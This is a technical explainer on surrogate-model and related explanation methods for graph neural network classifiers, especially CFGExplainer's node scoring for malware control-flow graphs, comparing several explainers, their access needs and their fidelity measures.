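# Surrogate-model explanations of graph classifiers: ranking nodes and extracting influential subgraphs

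## Graph classifiers, node embeddings and surrogate explanations

A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns one label to a whole graph. For example, it might label the graph of a molecule "mutagenic", or label the graph of a program with the name of a malware family. Many graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. They output a label and its probability, but don't show which parts of the graph mattered. In a surrogate-model explanation, an engineer fits a second model, the surrogate, to the behaviour of the classifier under study (the target classifier). The engineer then uses the surrogate to rank the nodes of a graph and presents the top-ranked nodes as the part of the graph behind the prediction.

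Surrogate explanations are useful in malware analysis. An analyst who receives the label "Zbot" for a program with several thousand pieces of code has to decide which pieces to read first. *CFGExplainer* (Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, 2022) presents a surrogate explainer for this situation.

### A program as two matrices

A control flow graph (CFG) shows the paths execution can take through a program. Its nodes are basic blocks. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) defines a basic block as a contiguous run of instructions with one entry point and one exit point. The graph's directed edges are the possible transitions between blocks. For instance, a block that ends in a conditional jump has two outgoing edges.

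The classifier takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, and entry (i, j) records whether an edge runs from node i to node j. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node. In the graphs that Herath and colleagues used, an entry of A is 1 if execution falls through or jumps from block i to block j, 2 if block i calls block j, and 0 otherwise. X has twelve columns of counts, including the numbers of arithmetic instructions, call instructions, string constants and outgoing edges. The largest graph in their data has 7,352 nodes.

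The choice of features limits what any later explanation can mean. With these twelve counts, a block that adds two registers and a block that subtracts them can have identical rows in X. An analyst who opens a highlighted block sees the instructions, but the classifier received only the counts. Shokouhinejad and colleagues keep much more detail. They encode each instruction as a vector of 439 numbers, pool the vectors within a block, and compress the result with a second network.

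### What one layer does

The classifier in *CFGExplainer* uses graph convolutional layers, which come from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's current vector, and $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is A with an extra edge from each node to itself, so that the mixing includes the node's own vector. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, counting self-edges. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

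The layer transforms every node's vector with the same weight matrix, replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours' vectors, and sets negative entries to zero. According to the documentation of PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*, a widely used implementation, node j contributes to node i with weight $1/\sqrt{d_j d_i}$, where $d_j$ and $d_i$ are the degrees of the two nodes. A neighbour with many connections therefore counts for less.

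In this example, three blocks form a row, a–b–c, with undirected edges. Each block has a single feature, which is 1 for block a because it contains a call instruction and 0 for the other two. The trainable weight is 1. With self-edges, a and c have degree 2 and b has degree 3, so a passes $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ of its value to b and keeps half.

| Block | Feature | After one layer | After two layers |
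|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| b | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Block c contains no call instruction and has no edge to a block that does, yet its value after two layers is 0.17, all of which came from a through b. We can't tell the origin from the value alone, because c would also end at 0.17 if a and b both had the feature 0 and c had 0.4. Real embeddings have many dimensions (128 in *CFGExplainer*) and lose less information, but they mix nodes in the same way.

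*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) states that after k rounds of aggregation, a node's vector captures the structure within k hops of the node. The classifier of Herath and colleagues has three layers, with one round per layer, so any score computed from one of its node embeddings reflects the block and its three-hop neighbourhood together. An analyst may find nothing remarkable in a high-scoring block because the evidence is two blocks away.

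The size of that neighbourhood depends on edge direction. Kipf and Welling wrote their layer for undirected graphs, but control-flow graphs are directed. The PyTorch Geometric version passes information from an edge's source to its target, so a block's embedding includes information from the blocks that could lead to it within three steps. If every block has two predecessors, that is up to 14 other blocks (2 + 4 + 8).

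In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) discuss an older technique that reads node importance directly from the final embeddings. They object that it assumes those embeddings reflect the importance of the input nodes, which is a heuristic and may be false. A surrogate trained on embeddings makes a weaker version of the same assumption, which is another reason to be cautious about starting from embeddings.

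### From node embeddings to one label

The target classifier Φ can be split into two parts. The embedding part Φe takes A and X and produces the matrix Z, whose rows are the nodes' final embeddings. The classifying part Φc takes Z and produces the label. Within Φc, a step called the readout turns the many node vectors into one answer for the graph. *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists the usual choices: the sum, mean or maximum of all node vectors, or a more elaborate function.

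The choice of sum, mean or maximum affects what can count as evidence. Xu and colleagues compared these operations as ways of combining a node's neighbours, and their comparison also applies to whole graphs. A sum preserves the number of nodes of each kind, a mean preserves only their proportions, and a maximum ignores repetition. Ten copies of a suspicious block can therefore change a sum substantially, but they produce the same maximum as one copy.

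Herath and colleagues instead use a single linear layer over all the node embeddings as their Φc. This requires every graph to have the same number of nodes, so they pad smaller graphs to 7,352 with empty, unconnected nodes. A linear layer like this ordinarily has separate weights for each position in the node list, so the order of the blocks can affect the label, which is impossible with a sum. The classifier reached 98% accuracy over eleven malware families and one benign class.

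### Explaining a single prediction

The explanations discussed here are post-hoc, meaning the engineer computes them after training and doesn't change the target classifier's weights. They are also what *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) calls local, because each one concerns a single input. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset.

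For a given program and label, Herath and colleagues ask for a node ranking and an explanatory subgraph. The ranking orders all the blocks by how much they contributed to the prediction, which gives the analyst a reading order. The subgraph $G_s$ is a part of the graph G that made the important contribution, and it shows how the selected blocks connect. The remainder is written ΔG, so $G = G_s + \Delta G$. Given a ranking, producing a subgraph takes almost no computation, since the engineer can keep, for example, the top 20% of nodes and the edges among them. Without a ranking, the engineer has to choose among $2^{|E|}$ possible selections from |E| edges, and the largest graph in their data has 13,576 edges.

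Both outputs describe the classifier, and only indirectly the program. Two classifiers can give the same program the same label based on different blocks, and a correct explainer should then return a different subgraph for each. If a classifier relies on a coincidental pattern in the training data, a correct explanation will highlight that pattern.

### Two things called a surrogate

In the wider literature on explainable AI, a surrogate is a simple model that a person can read. The survey by Yuan and colleagues describes the standard method, which is to sample inputs close to the one being explained, record the target model's predictions on them, fit a simple model such as a decision tree to those predictions, and derive the explanation from the simple model. This assumes that a simple model can approximate a complicated function near a given input. *PGM-Explainer* (2020) applies the method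 to GNNs using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which.

Herath and colleagues use "surrogate" differently, to mean a pair of neural networks that they train together on many graphs. The scorer, Θs, gives each node a score between 0 and 1 based on its embedding. The other network, Θc, predicts the label from the embeddings multiplied by the scores. The analyst reads the scores, not the weights of either network. The scorer is meant to make a search through subgraphs unnecessary.

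A decision-tree surrogate may copy the target poorly, but a reader can at least follow how it reached its answer, whereas a neural scorer is itself a black box. Yuan and colleagues made this complaint about RelEx, an explainer for node classification whose surrogate is a graph convolutional network. RelEx needs a further explanation method to interpret its surrogate, and they saw no reason not to apply that method directly to the target. This specific objection doesn't apply to *CFGExplainer*, whose scorer outputs node scores without further help. A more basic concern is that the scores may not reflect what the target used, and only tests on the target can settle that.

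They also need different access to the target. Herath and colleagues call their method model-agnostic because it uses none of the target's internal parameters. But it needs the embeddings Z, and Kakkad and colleagues class any method that requires embeddings as white-box. Someone who can only submit programs and receive labels could fit a decision tree to the answers but could not train this scorer.

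### Two things called fidelity

"Fidelity" is more confusing, because work on surrogates uses the term in both senses, and both produce a number that people cite as evidence for an explanation.

Surrogate agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target predict the same label. If they agree on 97 of 100 programs, surrogate agreement is 0.97. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines "surrogate fidelity" for classifiers the same way, and *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) similarly uses "fidelity" for how well a local surrogate matches the black box.

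The other is subgraph fidelity, which measures how the target's output changes when the evaluator alters the graph, without involving the surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the two usual measures. Fid+ is the change in the target's output after the explanatory subgraph is removed, and Fid− is the change when only that subgraph remains. A good explanation has a high Fid+ (the subgraph was necessary) and a low Fid− (the subgraph was sufficient). *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines necessity and sufficiency into one quantity called "faithfulness".

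A surrogate can agree perfectly with the target classifier and still score badly on subgraph fidelity. Suppose the target classifies a program as Zbot whenever it contains a certain decryption routine, and that this routine and a networking routine far away in the graph always occur together in the data. A surrogate that relies on the networking routine will agree with the target on every program in the data. Its explanation will highlight the networking routine, but deleting that routine will not change the target's classification.

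Neither number shows that the target has learned anything true about malware. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) demonstrated this for agreement, using networks that predict a quantity instead of a label. Some surrogates matched the network closely but predicted the data less well than a plain linear model fitted directly to the data.

Papers differ in which quantity they report, so this is worth checking. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) fits a simplified GNN to imitate the target, which concerns agreement, and then evaluates its explanations with Fid−. Herath and colleagues report that the target classifies the extracted subgraphs with about 70% accuracy on average for the top 20% of nodes. This is a measure of subgraph fidelity, and they don't report how often Θc agrees with the target. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*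 (2026) still uses the keep-or-remove protocol, with the caveat that cutting up a graph may produce inputs unlike any in the training data. It uses the scores to compare explainers under equal conditions, without claiming that the highlighted parts are semantically correct.

### From GNNExplainer to CFGExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented the first general method for explaining the predictions of any GNN. It runs a separate optimisation for each prediction to find a small subgraph and a few node features. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, considered this method too slow for large collections and too narrow to reveal anything about the classifier in general. Their PGExplainer trains one network on many graphs to score each edge from the embeddings of the two nodes it connects, and can then explain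 new graphs without retraining.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced SubgraphX a year later in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. They objected to ranking nodes or edges because the highest-scoring ones may be scattered across the graph, and because the importance of a group can't be inferred from the importance of its individual members. SubgraphX searches among connected subgraphs instead.

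In *CFGExplainer* (2022), Herath and colleagues returned to a trained scorer but used it to score nodes instead of edges, because each node in a CFG is a block of code, which is what an analyst reads. They accepted that the resulting subgraphs may be disconnected. They describe *CFGExplainer* as the first work to explain GNN-based malware classification. Shokouhinejad and colleagues have since addressed the same problem for a classifier that combines six expert models. They return to scoring edges, once per expert, and weight each expert's scores by its share in the final prediction.

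## Choosing which kind of surrogate to fit

An engineer can fit a regression, a Bayesian network, a decision tree or another neural network to a graph classifier, and several well-known explainers fit no surrogate. Before comparing these options, the engineer needs to know how many predictions need explaining, whether the labels belong to nodes or to whole graphs, and what the classifier exposes besides its predictions, because these facts rule out most of the options.

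### Scope, labels and access

An engineer can fit a new surrogate for each prediction, or one surrogate for the whole classifier. A surrogate for one prediction only has to imitate the classifier near one input, but every explanation requires new queries and another fit. A surrogate for the whole classifier is fitted once and reused for later explanations, but it has to be accurate across many more inputs. It can still explain single predictions. CFGExplainer, for example, trains one scorer on many programs and then explains one program at a time.

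Many GNN explainers were developed for node classification, where the model labels each node in one large graph. In a network of Bitcoin traders, it might label each account trustworthy or not. The neighbours of the node being explained have predictions of their own, so they can serve as training examples for the surrogate. The explainer can also ignore nodes more than L hops away, because a GNN with L layers cannot use them. Neither approach carries over to graph classification, because the model makes one prediction for the whole graph and any node may affect it.

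Access to the classifier comes in roughly three grades: outputs only, node embeddings, and gradients. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, so the engineer can use it to improve an explanation step by step instead of by trial and error. Even explainers that use only outputs usually require the ability to submit graphs directly, because they perturb the graph by altering the matrices A and X. But a commercial malware scanner accepts program files, so anyone who wants its verdict on a graph with one block missing would first have to build a program that has that graph.

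### What "model-agnostic" means

Researchers use "model-agnostic" to mean either that a method works on classifiers with many different architectures or that it needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. The second condition is much stronger.

*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) uses the strong sense. Its explainer uses only the target's outputs, so it can also handle models that are not neural networks and have no usable gradients, such as systems of weighted logical rules. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai) has the same restriction, allowing any number of queries but no calculation that uses the target's parameters.

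CFGExplainer is model-agnostic only in the weaker sense. Herath and colleagues need Z, the matrix of node vectors, for every program they train on or explain, so they can't explain a classifier that returns only a label. They also can't explain one that never computes node vectors, such as a decision tree on whole-program statistics, even with complete access to it. Since Z comes from the middle of the network, the method is mostly useful to people who run the classifier or have the cooperation of those who do.

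### Sparse regression on neighbouring nodes

Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, explain a node's label by looking at the nodes around it. They collect the nodes within N hops, with each node's features and the probability that the target assigns to the class in question. For every feature k, they build a matrix $\bar{K}^{(k)}$ whose entry (i, j) reflects how similar nodes i and j are on that feature. They build a matrix $\bar{L}$ of similarities between the predictions in the same way. After centring and scaling all the matrices, they solve

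$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar{L} - \sum_k \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2 + \rho\,\|\beta\|_1$$

The first term is small when a weighted sum of the feature similarities reproduces the prediction similarities. The second term is a penalty proportional to the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero. The explanation is the list of features with the largest weights. If nodes with similar numbers of call instructions tend to get similar predictions, the call count receives a large weight. Because the method compares similarities, it can detect a feature whose effect rises and then falls, which a linear regression might miss.

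When two features are nearly duplicates, the method tends to keep one and drop the other, so a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the target model didn't use it.

GraphLIME never alters the graph, so it doesn't have to query the target on unnatural inputs. But it measures an association across different nodes, not what would happen to the prediction if the node under study had different features.

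Huang and colleagues designed the method for node classification. It doesn't suit a malware classifier because it needs a separate prediction for every node and returns feature names ("call instructions") when the analyst wants blocks. Toyokuni and Yamada (2023) extended the method to select nodes in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), which covers a related method for quantum GNNs, this structural version fits its regression to altered copies of a graph and the target's predictions on them. Those predictions can be graph labels, so the structural version looks usable for graph classification. One variant favours connected groups of nodes or edges over scattered ones.

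### A Bayesian network fitted to perturbations

PGM-Explainer has a separate variant for graph labels. In each trial, every node has a fixed probability of having its features replaced with the average over all nodes. The engineer runs the target model on the altered graph and adds a row to a table. The row has a 0 or 1 for each node, showing whether its features were replaced, and a final 0 or 1 showing whether the model's prediction changed significantly.

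Statistical tests then discard the nodes whose columns are unrelated to the final column. A search procedure builds a Bayesian network from the remaining columns, making one small change at a time and keeping those that improve a score for fit minus a penalty for complexity. Unlike a list of node scores, the network can represent that altering block a changes the label only when block b changes too. GraphSVX, another method in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, fits a weighted linear regression to similar data, and its coefficients can't represent such a combination.

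Vu and Thai tested this advantage by building a synthetic dataset in which a node's role depends on several neighbours jointly. PGM-Explainer identified the right nodes with an accuracy of 0.95. A version of SHAP, which divides a prediction into additive shares, reached 0.74, and GNNExplainer reached 0.61.

The test of PGM-Explainer on graph labels used images of handwritten digits, converted into graphs whose nodes are small regions of similar brightness. Explanations took 400 trials each and contained about three nodes on average. Ten people rated the explanations of 48 graphs and gave PGM-Explainer much higher marks than its two rivals. The raters could judge whether a region looks important for recognising a digit, but they couldn't know what the network had used, so their ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible and only weak evidence that they are correct.

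Large programs would be much harder. Testing each of the 7,352 blocks in Herath and colleagues' largest program at the conventional 5% threshold would let about 370 irrelevant blocks pass by chance. In *Distill n' Explain*, Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues ran PGM-Explainer for comparison and found that it got worse as the number of candidates grew. On one of the Bitcoin networks, 87% of its top three accounts were acceptable when it considered only direct neighbours. This fell to 67% when candidates could be up to three hops away, the maximum distance at which a node can affect the three-layer target's output. On Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, one explanation could take up to an hour.

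Perturbing features is also awkward for control flow graphs. In the data of Herath and colleagues, one of the twelve block features is the number of outgoing edges. If the engineer replaces that number with an average but leaves the edges alone, the feature matrix X no longer matches the adjacency matrix A.

### A second neural network near one node

Zhang and colleagues sample connected subgraphs around the node that they want to explain. The sampling spreads outwards from that node and follows each edge with a fixed probability, so nearby nodes appear more often than distant ones. They record the target's output on each sample and train a graph convolutional network g to reproduce these outputs. They then learn a mask M over the edges of the original neighbourhood by minimising

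$$L\big(Y,\ g(A \odot M)\big) + \Psi(M)$$

Y is the class the target predicted, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two matrices. L is large when g's output on the masked graph is far from Y, and Ψ is large when the mask keeps many edges. The entries of M are the edge scores.

Learning a mask this way requires gradients, and the surrogate g has them even when the target doesn't. This answers Yuan and colleagues' objection that the mask could be learned directly on the target. An engineer who can compute gradients through the target doesn't have this reason to train g, and training it adds a source of error, because the mask may explain g correctly where g and the target differ.

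The published results don't show much gain in quality to compensate. On a synthetic dataset of trees with small grids attached, the better version of RelEx ranked a correct edge above an incorrect one 59% of the time, compared with 57% for GNNExplainer and 50% expected from a random order. Zhang and colleagues also built RelEx for node classification, and with a graph label there is no obvious node to start sampling from.

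### A linear network distilled from the target

Distill n' Explain also uses a GNN as its surrogate, but one simple enough to take apart algebraically. Let S be the normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ from the graph convolutional layer. The surrogate's predictions are

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}(S^L X\,\Theta)$$

Multiplying by $S^L$ mixes each node's features with those of nodes up to L hops away. Θ is the only matrix of trainable weights, and softmax turns a node's class scores into probabilities. Pereira and colleagues choose Θ to minimise the mismatch between the target's predicted probabilities and the surrogate's across all nodes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one in this way is called distillation. It requires only the target's output probabilities.

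To explain the prediction for node i, they look for a vector e with one weight per node:

$$\min_{e \in \Delta}\ \big\|\,S^L_i\,(\mathrm{diag}(e) - I)\,X\,\Theta\,\big\|_2^2$$

$S^L_i$ is row i of $S^L$, and diag(e) multiplies each node's features by its weight. The expression inside the norm is therefore the change in node i's class scores from applying the weights. If every weight were 1, the change would be zero and the explanation would be useless. The constraint Δ excludes that solution by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The weights then have to favour some nodes over others. The problem is convex, so a suitable solver will find the global optimum.

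The faster version, FastDnX, needs no solver. Because the surrogate is linear up to the softmax, node i's class scores $q_i$ are a sum with one term per node j, plus a constant b:

$$q_i = \sum_j S^L_{ij} X_j \Theta + b, \qquad c_j = \big(S^L_{ij} X_j \Theta\big)\cdot(q_i - b)$$

The contribution $c_j$ is large when node j's term is large and points in the same direction as the total.

In the row of three blocks a–b–c from the previous section, block c's value of 0.17 could come from a feature of 1 in block a or from a feature of 0.4 in c itself. The decomposition distinguishes the two cases because the only non-zero term in the sum for c is a's (0.17 × 1) in the first case and c's own (0.42 × 0.4) in the second.

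How much this reveals about the target depends on how closely the surrogate matches it. Pereira and colleagues prove a bound on how much the target's output can change when the explanation's weights are applied to the graph. The bound is a term for the change in the surrogate's output plus 2α, where α bounds the difference between the two models' outputs. The factor of 2 appears because the proof substitutes one model's output for the other's twice, once on the full graph and once on the weighted graph. So α must hold on weighted graphs too, but distillation compares the models only on the original graph, and high agreement there doesn't establish that it does.

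On eight datasets, surrogate agreement ranged from 86.6% to 99.9%, and distillation took 3 to 32 seconds. Agreement was lowest on a benchmark where the explanations still beat those of all three competing methods. This benchmark attaches small patterns of nodes to a random background graph, and the correct explanation consists of the nodes in the pattern. The surrogate often confused roles within a pattern, but it could distinguish pattern nodes from background nodes, the only distinction that affected the explanation score.

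Pereira and colleagues then tried ranking each node j by the entry $S^3_{ij}$, which depends only on the graph, not on the target. This ranking would have come first on all six synthetic datasets in their main comparison, with accuracies between 90.4% and 99.9%. The synthetic results for PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer also come from these datasets or close relatives of them. High accuracy on such datasets is therefore poor evidence that an explainer has found what a particular target uses.

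Speed is a more certain advantage. FastDnX was more than forty thousand times faster than PGM-Explainer on the Bitcoin networks, with a share of the distillation time included. But Pereira and colleagues developed the method for node labels and don't expect it to work well on graph labels without changes. The obstacle is getting the surrogate to agree with the classifier, since linear GNNs of this kind do well on node labels but fall behind modern GNNs on graph labels. If a linear surrogate adds up its node scores to get a graph score, each node's contribution can still be read from the sum.

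### A decision tree over graph features

*Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features* (2023) presents ProvExplainer, a surrogate for intrusion detection systems. The targets classify provenance graphs, which record how the processes, files and network connections on a computer interact. The engineer describes each graph with numbers, such as how often certain small subgraph patterns occur and how central the nodes are. A single decision tree then learns to predict the target's label from these numbers. The explanation for a graph is its path through the tree, for example "more than five occurrences of this pattern, and few highly connected nodes".

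The method suits graph labels and requires only the target's outputs. However, the tree scores properties of the whole graph. An analyst who learns that a pattern's count was decisive can find its occurrences, but the threshold doesn't rank them.

The 2023 version reports 95% agreement with the target on program classification and 99% on malware detection, where the tree used features tailored to the task. The October 2025 revision lists only the 95% figure among its contributions. Its detailed results use weighted F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases for each class, then averages over the classes in proportion to their size. This score is usually close to the share of matching labels, but it isn't the same measure. For targets that are graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, the averages are 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98, and the lowest single value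 is 0.85. So 95% fairly describes a typical case, but some trees do considerably worse.

Any such figure also depends on the mix of classes. If the target labels 95% of programs benign, a tree that always predicts "benign" matches it on 95% of programs but explains nothing.

### Explainers that query the target directly

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX evaluate possible explanations using the target's own response, so they avoid the errors that come from a surrogate imitating the target poorly. Their explanations can still be wrong if the target behaves strangely on incomplete graphs.

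GNNExplainer learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the adjacency matrix. It multiplies each entry by its mask value, runs the target on the result, and uses gradients to adjust the mask to preserve the prediction with as few edges as possible. In theory, this maximises the mutual information between the prediction and the masked graph, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The engineer then removes the edges with the lowest scores.

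This works only if the target accepts fractional edges. Vu and Thai couldn't run GNNExplainer on their digit classifier because the implementation didn't accept them. The graphs of Herath and colleagues have another problem because they encode a call as 2 and a jump as 1. A mask value of 0.5 on a call turns it into a jump, so the target receives a different kind of edge instead of a weaker one.

PGExplainer avoids repeating this optimisation for every graph by training a network to predict the mask. For each edge, the network takes the concatenated embeddings of the two end nodes and outputs a probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer samples graphs according to these probabilities and adjusts the network so that the target's predictions on the samples match its original predictions. The method requires access to the target's embeddings and gradients.

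PGExplainer is the method most similar to CFGExplainer. The main difference is that PGExplainer uses the target classifier to evaluate the scores during training, while CFGExplainer uses its own second network, Θc, and so doesn't need the target's gradients.

Herath and colleagues give memory as another reason to score nodes. With N nodes and embeddings of length f, their input has N × f entries, while PGExplainer's could have N² × 2f. For 7,352 nodes and f = 128, that is under one million numbers against almost 14 billion. But the larger figure assumes a vector for every possible pair of nodes. The largest graph has only 13,576 edges, and storing vectors for those alone would take about 3.5 million numbers, so scoring nodes still saves memory, but much less than the formula implies.

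SubgraphX searches a tree whose root is the whole graph. Each step down the tree removes a node, and Monte Carlo tree search mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far. A subgraph's score is an estimate of its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a player adds to every possible group of other players. Suppose the target gives a program a 0.9 probability of being Zbot if at least one of two blocks is present, and 0.1 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so a test that deletes one block at a time would score both at zero. The Shapley value of each block is 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it adds when the other is absent and the 0 it adds when the other is present. SubgraphX treats a candidate subgraph as one player, so a subgraph that contains both blocks gets the full 0.8. The method uses only the target's outputs, but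 it requires a great many of them and a new search for every graph.

For some targets, node scores can be computed without a surrogate or a search. Kakkad and colleagues describe CAM, which applies to classifiers that average the node embeddings and pass the average through a linear layer. CAM scores each node by multiplying its embedding by the layer's weights for the predicted class. The classifier of Herath and colleagues also ends in a linear layer over the node embeddings, so its score for each class is an exact sum of one term per node plus a constant. An engineer with access to that layer could compute the terms directly. Yuan and colleagues' caution about final embeddings applies both to these terms and to a scorer trained on Z. The case for a trained scorer is strongest when the engineer has the embeddings but not the weights, or when the classifying part is not linear.

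### Matching the method to the job

Someone who has only the outputs of a graph classifier can use PGM-Explainer or SubgraphX on small graphs, or fit a decision tree if they have many graphs and can accept an explanation in terms of graph features. An engineer with access to gradients can run GNNExplainer for an occasional prediction, while PGExplainer makes more sense for a steady stream of them. CFGExplainer suits a team that runs its own classifier, has many programs to explain and wants a ranking of blocks. GraphLIME, RelEx and Distill n' Explain are methods for node classification, so an engineer would have to adapt them to explain graph labels.

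| Method | Access needed | Unit scored | Cost per explanation | Suitable for graph labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | Outputs for neighbouring nodes | Node feature | One sparse regression | No; the structural extension selects nodes or edges |
| PGM-Explainer | Outputs on altered graphs | Node | Hundreds or thousands of queries, then a network search | Yes, for small graphs |
| RelEx | Outputs on sampled subgraphs | Edge | Many queries, training of a GNN, then a mask optimisation | No |
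| Distill n' Explain | Output probabilities | Node | One convex problem, or a direct formula, after a single distillation | Not without a stronger surrogate |
| ProvExplainer | Outputs | Graph feature | Feature calculation and one path through a tree | Yes |
| CFGExplainer | Node embeddings and labels | Node | A few passes through a trained scorer | Yes |
| GNNExplainer | Gradients | Edge | A new optimisation through the target | Yes |
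| PGExplainer | Node embeddings and gradients | Edge | One pass through a trained network | Yes |
| SubgraphX | Outputs on subgraphs | Connected subgraph | A new tree search with many queries | Yes, but slow on large graphs |

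## Training a surrogate to score nodes from their embeddings

CFGExplainer's scorer learns which blocks matter without any labeled examples of important blocks, because labeling them would require an analyst to read every block of every training program. Herath and colleagues instead connect the scorer to a second network that predicts the target's label from the scored embeddings. They train both networks on that label alone, so the node scores are a by-product of classification.

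### The two networks

The scorer Θs is a small feed-forward network that takes the 128 numbers of one node's embedding and returns a single number. It has three dense layers of 64, 32 and 1 units, where each unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The last layer applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number a into a value between 0 and 1.

The scorer applies the same weights to every node, so it needs only about 10,000 weights and always gives nodes with identical embeddings identical scores. Its only information about the rest of the program is what the target's graph layers have already mixed into the node's embedding. For example, it can't lower a block's score when the program contains ten similar blocks.

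The classifier Θc has dense layers of 64, 32 and 16 units and a final softmax layer that gives probabilities for the 12 classes. Its input is the embeddings, each multiplied by its score. Herath and colleagues considered giving Θc the scores as a separate input. They accept that this might have produced a better classifier, but it would not have helped the scorer learn how to weight the embeddings, because Θc could have classified graphs without using the scores. Multiplication prevents this by scaling every embedding before Θc receives it.

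### One round of training

Training starts with random weights in Θs and Θc and a finished target, whose weights never change. In each round, the algorithm draws a random batch of m programs and does the following for each program i:

1. Compute the node embeddings with the target: $Z_i = \Phi_e(A_i, X_i)$.
2. Compute the target's predicted label: $C_i = \Phi_c(Z_i)$.
3. Score every node: $\Psi = \Theta_s(Z_i)$.
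4. Multiply each node's embedding by its score: $\tilde{z}_j = \Psi_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is row j of $Z_i$.
5. Compute class probabilities from the weighted embeddings: $Y_i = \Theta_c(\tilde{Z}_i)$.
6. Add $\log Y_i[C_i]$, the log of the probability given to the target's label, to a running total.

At the end of the batch, the algorithm divides the total by −m to get the negative log-likelihood:

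$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log Y_i[C_i]$$

A program adds 0.11 to the sum if Θc gives the target's label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. It would add 2.48 if all 12 classes were given equal probability. Adam, a form of gradient descent, then adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce L.

The labels in step 2 are the target's predictions, which may differ from the true malware families. The target is 98% accurate, so they differ for only about two programs in a hundred, but an analyst may especially want those explained. If the target misclassifies a Zbot sample as Zlob, training on the true label would fit the scorer to signs of Zbot, when the analyst needs to know what led to the Zlob prediction. The predicted label omits the target's probabilities, so a program with a 51% predicted probability of being Zbot counts the same as one with 99%. An engineer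 with access to these probabilities could train Θc to match them instead, as Distill n' Explain does with its linear surrogate.

Herath and colleagues use "epoch" to mean a single batch, while most software uses it to mean a full pass through the data. Because the target is frozen, steps 1 and 2 give the same result every time, so an engineer reimplementing the algorithm can run them once and store the output, which takes about 4 GB for the 1,056 programs in their dataset.

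They also add 10⁻²⁰ to the probability before taking the logarithm, because log 0 is undefined. This prevents a crash, but if the probability has been rounded to exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, and the networks learn nothing from the program they got most wrong. Computing the log-probability directly from the softmax inputs avoids both problems.

### Why the target stays frozen

If training the surrogate changed the target classifier, the scores would describe a different classifier from the one the analyst uses. Herath and colleagues add that the embeddings must stay fixed for a learned score to reflect a node's importance. They say this is why they train a new classifier, Θc, instead of training Φc further, which would change the target.

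This is a good reason to freeze the target, but it doesn't rule out reusing Φc. An engineer can freeze Φc, pass the weighted embeddings through it, and use the gradients to train only the scorer, much as PGExplainer does.

A new classifier Θc does not need the target's gradients and can adapt to embeddings that the scores have shrunk, whereas Φc learned from full-sized embeddings and may produce arbitrary outputs for shrunken ones. However, Θc is less closely connected to the target because it may reproduce the label from different blocks, as in the earlier example of the decryption and networking routines.

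### What makes a score rise

For a single program, the gradient of the loss with respect to node j's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Psi_j} = z_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{z}_j} = \sum_{k=1}^{128} z_{jk}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{z}_{jk}}$$

Each derivative in the sum measures how the loss changes with a small increase in one of the 128 numbers that Θc receives for node j. Changing the score only scales the whole embedding $z_j$, so the gradient for the score is the sum of these derivatives, each multiplied by the matching entry of $z_j$. If the gradient is negative, scaling up the embedding lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises the score. For example, a two-number embedding (2, 1) with derivatives (−0.3, 0.1) gives a gradient of 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5, so the score rises.

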